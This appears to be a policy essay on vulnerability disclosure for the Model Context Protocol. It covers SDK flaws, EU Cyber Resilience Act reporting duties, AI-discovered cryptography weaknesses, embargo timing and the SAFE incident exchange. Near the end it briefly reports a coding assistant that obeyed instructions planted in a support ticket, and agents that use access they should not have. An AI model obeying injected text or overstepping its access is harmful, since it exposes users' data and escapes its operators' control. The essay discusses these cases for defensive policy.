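| Reported behaviour | Did it break an existing rule? | Could the vulnerable vendor fix it alone? | Where the repair belongs |
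|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth audience flaw | No | No | Specification |
| DNS rebinding in MCP's SDKs | Yes | Yes, but each would repeat the same work | SDK |
| Strangers choosing stdio commands | No rule for the SDK | Yes | Application, with a safer SDK function as hardening |
| Request forgery in server tools | No MCP rule | Yes | Server, with a safe shared function as hardening |

The official SDKs have also had flaws that were not the result of careless application developers. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported a flaw in the Python SDK that let malicious servers redirect sign-in exchanges and steal credentials. The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. Billieres, in *MCP Security Research*, describes request forgery in the Python and TypeScript SDKs, where a malicious server could choose an address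 for the client to fetch during sign-in. Developers who used the SDKs as intended inherited these flaws, so the SDK maintainers had to fix them.

Even when each team is responsible for its own mistake, the steward can make such mistakes less common. Syed's draft cites three public reports of request forgery in a web-fetching server from the MCP project's own collection of examples. If developers copied that server, the project helped to spread the problem. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn’t inevitable* that ecosystems copy whatever is easiest, and recommends enforceable minimum standards, tests and safe defaults. The steward could follow that advice by adding a fetching function to the SDKs that refuses internal addresses unless the operator lists them. The list is needed because some servers exist to reach internal systems and would be useless under a flat ban.

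Written rules also make later disputes easier to settle. Vulners' *CVE-2026-45609* reports that a security library omitted protections against request forgery that MCP's guidance makes mandatory, so the finder could cite the guidance and show what was missing. OX had no such text to cite for stdio, so the argument was about what design would be reasonable. More disputes of that kind are likely because, in the view of Akamai researcher Meiri, the July 2026 revision leaves building critical security boundaries entirely to developers.

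### What a finder can do after a refusal

A finder whose report the maintainers reject has several options, but none of them can force MCP to change.

**A finder can request a CVE elsewhere.** The Model Context Protocol project gets its CVE identifiers through GitHub when it prepares an advisory, so a rejected report normally doesn't get one that way. Under the CVE program's dispute procedure, the finder can object first to the numbering authority, then to the *Root* organisation that supervises it, and finally to a Top-Level Root such as MITRE. If people still disagree about a published record, it can be labelled "disputed". MITRE gave identifiers to the OAuth audience flaw, so a specification can have one even if its steward isn't a numbering authority. But a CVE doesn't oblige anyone to write a fix, and one that listed every product using stdio as vulnerable could mislead security teams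 into wasting time on products in which no stranger can choose the command.

One option is to bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose opinion would carry more weight than that of a company selling a remedy. CERT/CC can't overrule the maintainers, but it could also help in a case like OX's, with dozens of affected products, whether or not it considered the SDK flawed.

The finder can ask for a vote by proposing a change to MCP through the public process. Secrecy is no longer an obstacle if the maintainers regard the behaviour as normal and don't object to publication. But Anthropic's two leads could veto the proposal even if the core maintainers voted for it.

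One could leave such votes to the four core maintainers who work for other companies. That might not have changed the outcome for stdio. According to bdtechtalks, Microsoft also considered the behaviour to be by design. flyingpenguin reports that Google's Gemini-CLI team called it a known issue and planned no near-term fix. All companies that make MCP clients would have had to adapt to OX's proposed change, so they shared a reason to refuse it.

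**Disputes over whether a behaviour is a flaw could go to the Security Interest Group.** Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, first dated 13 June 2026, about two months after OX published, puts the isolation of stdio processes within the group's scope and lists disclosure for SDKs as work in progress. Both people who run the group are from Anthropic, but the participants include people from the retailer Nordstrom and Saxo Bank, companies that probably have more to lose from an unsafe default than from a breaking change. The project could let the group demand a written decision from the core maintainers, with reasons and the names of those who took part, which would have shown who refused OX.

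**Publishing** was OX's main recourse. It didn't get the SDKs changed, but it put pressure on dozens of other projects and led at least one developer, Smimite, to audit a server that OX hadn't tested. However, when a finder publishes, no one rules on whether the reported behaviour is a flaw, and a finder who wants attention has a reason to choose the largest number available.

Publicly naming a service can also expose people who have no say in the dispute. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings. The publicity may make the owners act sooner, but it also helps attackers find targets, and the veterans can't repair the server or easily take their claims elsewhere.

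## What do reporting laws and bug finding by AI change?

OX Security could choose whether to publish its findings about stdio, and Anthropic had no legal duty to respond in a particular way. But since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. AI also makes private disclosure riskier, because somebody else is more likely to find a flaw while vendors are still preparing fixes.

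### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements". Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that this covers practically all information technology products, both hardware and software. Most of the rules start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosures had mainly been voluntary until then, and think the new duties may push companies to fix flaws.

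Manufacturers must report an *actively exploited vulnerability*, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker taking over their software release process. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. ENISA also runs the website where manufacturers submit their reports.

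| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

If company A learned of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. These deadlines don't limit how long the repair may take.

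Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. A customer complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadline, and the duty to report continues after a company stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Companies don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws.

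The Act has lighter rules for an *open-source software steward*, an organisation other than a manufacturer that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. According to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, which quotes the Act, a steward must document a cybersecurity policy, including how developers should handle vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. The authorities can demand corrective action from a steward but can't fine it, according to the unofficial CRA Compliance Hub's *Open-source software steward*.

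According to ENISA, stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives September 2026, but ENISA's date is more reliable because ENISA cites the article of the Act that sets it.

### Who reports if attackers exploit an MCP SDK?

Suppose attackers use a flaw in the official Python SDK to steal tokens from A's desktop assistant, which A sells in the EU. A must report the flaw even though others wrote the code, because the maker of a finished product must report exploited flaws in its components. ENISA refers companies to the European Commission's guidance on whether every other manufacturer that uses the component must report it too.

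Company B uses the same SDK in its online file store. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance distinguishes software that customers run themselves from software they only access over the internet, and the Act doesn't cover the second kind by itself. B therefore probably has no duty to report under the Act. That could change if B also sells an app that depends on the server, since a product can include the remote processing it needs.

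The Linux Foundation's position depends on the date. LF Energy says the foundation's project-hosting companies will act as legal stewards and file the reports, and the projects will alert those companies to attacks. For MCP, the steward would presumably be LF Projects, LLC. The Agentic AI Foundation's board and MCP's core maintainers would have no separate reporting duty.

| Party | If attackers exploit the SDK now | From 11 December 2027 |
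|---|---|---|
| Company A, which sells a product containing the SDK | Must report | Must report |
| Company B, which only runs an online service | Probably no duty under this Act | Probably no duty under this Act |
| The legal steward, presumably LF Projects, LLC | May report voluntarily | Must report to the extent that it is involved in the SDK's development |
| An individual MCP maintainer | No duty from that role alone | No duty from that role alone |

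So today the company that ships the SDK has to file the reports, and from December 2027 the foundation probably will too. How far the foundation is "involved in the development" is debatable, because the engineers who write the SDKs mostly work for other companies. This matters less in practice because the foundation has promised to file the reports.

Having the final say doesn't make MCP's lead maintainers legal stewards. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) says this of chief maintainers, and even of a "benevolent dictator for life", the title MCP gives its leads. Their employer, Anthropic, has to report exploited flaws in the products it sells. It is less certain whether a company that gives a project only incidental support counts as a steward. The Commission's final guidance didn't exempt such organisations, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes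 Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

The Act doesn't cover a specification on its own. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces the Act's definition of a product as "a software or hardware product", and a specification is a document. LF Energy likewise tells projects that publish no software that the Act isn't relevant to them. MCP publishes software, so the project as a whole can't rely on this exception.

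However, attackers can only exploit a specification flaw through a product, and that product's manufacturer must report it. If attackers had used the flaw in the OAuth audience case, the makers of vulnerable apps would have had to report it, but the IETF, which published the faulty text, would not. The authorities might receive dozens of reports about one mistake but have no power under these rules to make the specification's steward correct it. From December 2027, when the rest of the Act starts to apply, manufacturers will at least have to tell a component's maintainers about flaws they find in it, a duty that SAFECode, an industry group, stresses.

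### What a report does to an embargo

The Act conflicts with embargoes less than its 24-hour deadline suggests. A flaw that a researcher has disclosed privately, and that nobody has exploited, doesn't have to be reported to the authorities. Once an attack has happened, CERT/CC's guidance already favours publishing advice quickly. The Act mostly affects the period between the first sign of an attack and the release of a fix.

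During that period more people learn about the flaw. If A sells its assistant throughout the EU, as many as 27 national teams and ENISA could receive the report. At the 1% leak rate used earlier, there would be a 25% chance of those 28 recipients alone leaking it. Their list of flaws that attackers can still use would also be worth stealing. The other vendors may know less than these authorities, because A must report to the authorities and inform its users but has no duty to tell its competitors.

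A national team can delay sharing a report in "particularly exceptional circumstances". According to ENISA's instructions, a company can invoke these circumstances only in its 72-hour notification of an exploited vulnerability. ENISA then receives only part of the information until the national team releases the rest. Under the European Union's supplementary rules, the team can delay sharing, among other grounds, if it is acting as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. A vendor that expects a long embargo therefore has a reason to involve its national team as a coordinator before any attack.

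The draft of those rules also allowed a delay if a remedy would be ready within 72 hours, or if the report contained enough detail for someone to build an attack. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act*, two industry groups asked for more flexibility because manufacturers often need longer than 72 hours to develop and test a remedy. Their concern is valid for shared flaws, because even if A could fix its assistant in three days, it might have to wait for a fix to an SDK that other companies also use.

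The duty to inform users is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability must tell affected users about it and any steps they can take to protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the national team may tell them instead. SDK maintainers seldom know who their users are, so for most open-source projects a notice probably has to be public, as the Linux Foundation's *Step 3* observes. A useful notice could name the MCP feature to switch off without explaining the attack, but it would still help attackers decide where to look.

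A reporting law, like the publication dates discussed earlier, makes a product maker bear a larger share of the harm from a flaw, which gives the maker a stronger reason to press for a repair. The law has less effect on a steward that has no products and faces no risk of a fine.

### Lattice cryptography and the outside panel

AI can now find weaknesses in the mathematics behind shared standards as well as in the code that implements them. In November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, which hides a secret in a grid with a very large number of dimensions. The secret is very hard to find without the key. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. Both standards are meant to resist quantum computers,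 which could eventually break much of today's encryption.

Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them 14 days later. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group was a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

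The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the work grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth. For example, if an attack took 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by 2²⁵⁶. If it took *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same doubling would multiply the work by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

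ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach higher security levels by keeping *n* at 256 and adding more components. The panel estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and other results in the collection strengthened the case for *unstructured* lattices.

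But the panel expected others to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also wanted standards bodies to add alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

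NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own work, the same conflict of interest MCP's designers have when they assess a report about MCP. But in this case the outside panel had already published its reasons, and Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. A company deciding whether to trust ML-KEM therefore didn't have to rely on NIST's or Anthropic's word.

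No vendor had a patch to write, as it would in an ordinary embargo, so the two private weeks went into working out how serious the results were. An expert assessment was therefore available as soon as the public could read the results, although people had speculated for days about a "bombshell" in encryption. For disputed reports about the specification, MCP's maintainers could similarly ask a few outside experts to publish an opinion along with the advisory. These experts would need to be independent of both the finder and the maintainers, whereas Anthropic chose whom to brief early.

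### Findings that stayed secret

A second set of AI discoveries went very differently. On 2 December, US security agencies disclosed that several AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography currently in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's new standards.

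The statement suggests that separate groups can independently find the same weaknesses. Two companies, working separately, had in recent months found some weaknesses that had always existed. They didn't say they had found the same ones, so the statement doesn't provide a measured rate of rediscovery. But they clearly take the possibility seriously, since they noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

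In response, both companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened safeguards meant to stop those models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

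*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the official secrecy. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so outsiders pieced together clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers might be able to attack a common type of elliptic curve. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the two main foundations of web encryption, were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Kaminsky's partial warning in 2008 had led to similar guessing.

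MCP depends on the outcome because its remote connections rely on web encryption to protect bearer tokens. Its maintainers can't repair elliptic curves, and they have no obvious way to learn before the public does which ones to avoid. A government deciding who gets early notice may overlook a protocol's steward.

Governments may also want to use a flaw before anyone repairs it. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Soghoian would prefer NIST to speak for the government and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a first look would give it a conflict of interest at least as serious as that of a steward that has its own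 products.

### How rediscovery shortens the useful embargo

Earlier, the comparison between secrecy and immediate publication used a fixed chance that attackers already knew about a flaw. AI makes it more important that this chance grows every day. If attackers have a daily chance *r* of finding the flaw, the chance that they have found it by day *t* is

*q*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

Let *u*(*t*) be the share of users whose vendors still have no fix on day *t*. As before, *h* is the daily harm if everyone knows about the flaw and no user has a fix, and *g* is the daily harm from secret attacks. If vendors hold all their fixes for a joint release, waiting one more day does less harm than publishing as long as

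*h* *u*(*t*) > *g* *q*(*t*).

The left side is the harm that publication would do that day to users without a fix. The right side is the expected harm from attackers who already know, and it falls on everyone because nobody has received a fix yet. Suppose that *h* is 100 and *g* is 40, as before, and that *u* halves every 30 days as vendors finish their work. Ignoring leaks and the time users take to install a fix gives these results, with the last column rounded to the nearest five days:

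| Daily chance of rediscovery by attackers | Chance they know by day 90 | Days until the chance reaches 10% | Embargo that does least harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 105 | 130 days |
| 0.5% | 36% | 21 | 85 days |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 70 days |
| 2% | 84% | 5 | 55 days |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. If the daily chance of rediscovery rises twentyfold, the best embargo shortens from 130 days to 55, but it is still useful. A coordinator who refused to accept more than a 10% chance of rediscovery during the embargo would instead shorten it from 105 days to 5, which would expose the customers of nearly every vendor.

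The best way to shorten an embargo is to write fixes faster. If *u* halved every 10 days instead of every 30, the best embargo at a 1% daily chance would fall from 70 days to 30, with less harm overall. AI may help. The cryptography panel used AI models to improve Anthropic's attack and estimate its cost, and vendors could use similar tools to reproduce a report, look for related flaws and test a patch. Testing across companies is harder to speed up, because A can't tell from its own code whether a change will break D's authorization server.

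AI can also be a reason for a longer embargo. In 2008 an outsider needed about two days to work out Kaminsky's attack from the patch. If an AI system can do that in an hour, users without a fix are in more danger as soon as the first patch appears. Doubling *h* to 200 in the example, with a 1% daily chance of rediscovery, lengthens the best embargo from 70 days to 90. Faster attacks also make it nearly pointless to withhold details after a patch is public, so vendors would do better to release their fixes together and explain them immediately.

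Maintainers' time is another constraint. Suppose a volunteer team can check five reports a week and AI tools help finders send it eight. After ten weeks, 30 reports are waiting, and a team that takes them in order won't get to a new one for six weeks. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge OX's report directly, though a backlog may not have been the reason. A 45-day deadline would have expired before they answered, and publishing then would have left users exposed without speeding up any work already under way. Finders who use AI could shorten the queue by reproducing each flaw before reporting it, sending related flaws as one report and including a tested fix.

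Defenders of short embargoes can reply that a backlog doesn't slow attackers down, because someone with the same AI tool can find a flaw wherever its report is in the queue. This suggests sorting reports partly by how easily others could find the flaw. If two flaws are equally harmful, one that an AI system found in a public SDK with a simple request deserves a shorter deadline than one that took specialists months to find.

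Even 130 days would be far too short for everyone to change cryptographic systems. Supporters of secrecy can fairly point out that publishing an attack on web encryption would endanger people who couldn't replace it for years. But the companies themselves argue for hurrying because others may make the same discovery, so secrecy is only useful if people are told enough to start replacing the old methods. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

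For MCP, the sensible default is probably an embargo of a few weeks for an SDK flaw and up to two or three months for a specification flaw that several vendors must fix together. CERT/CC's usual reasons for extending or ending an embargo would still apply. A formal revision as slow as the 25-month OAuth repair would outlast either embargo, so the steward would have to publish a binding interim rule with the fixes and revise the full text afterwards.

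### When there is no patch to release

Some failures of AI agents don't fit coordinated disclosure, such as the Supabase case, in which a coding assistant obeyed text in a support ticket. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued more generally that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish.

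The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group started by NVIDIA with more than 120 member organisations, published the plan on 4 August 2026. Contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice, tests and detection rules.

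SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the aviation industry can learn from them. Krell thinks reports of near misses are especially valuable because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. People who fear blame won't report such events, so SAFE would focus on learning and leave enforcement to others.

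SAFE's draft calls for independent governance so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. This addresses the concern that a steward would learn of flaws before others do, though companies that sell AI security products helped write the draft. The members would have to decide who sees raw reports and how quickly SAFE must warn an affected company. Confidentiality could also limit these warnings, since one detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company had the incident.

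Reporting to SAFE wouldn't replace a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act also lets anyone report near misses voluntarily, but ENISA hasn't yet added that function to its website. Until it does, a company whose agent nearly leaked a customer's files through an MCP server can contact its national team directly. An exchange like SAFE would be more useful for finding out whether the same thing had nearly happened to other companies. MCP's maintainers would need that kind of evidence to decide whether a repeated mistake calls for a change to the protocol.
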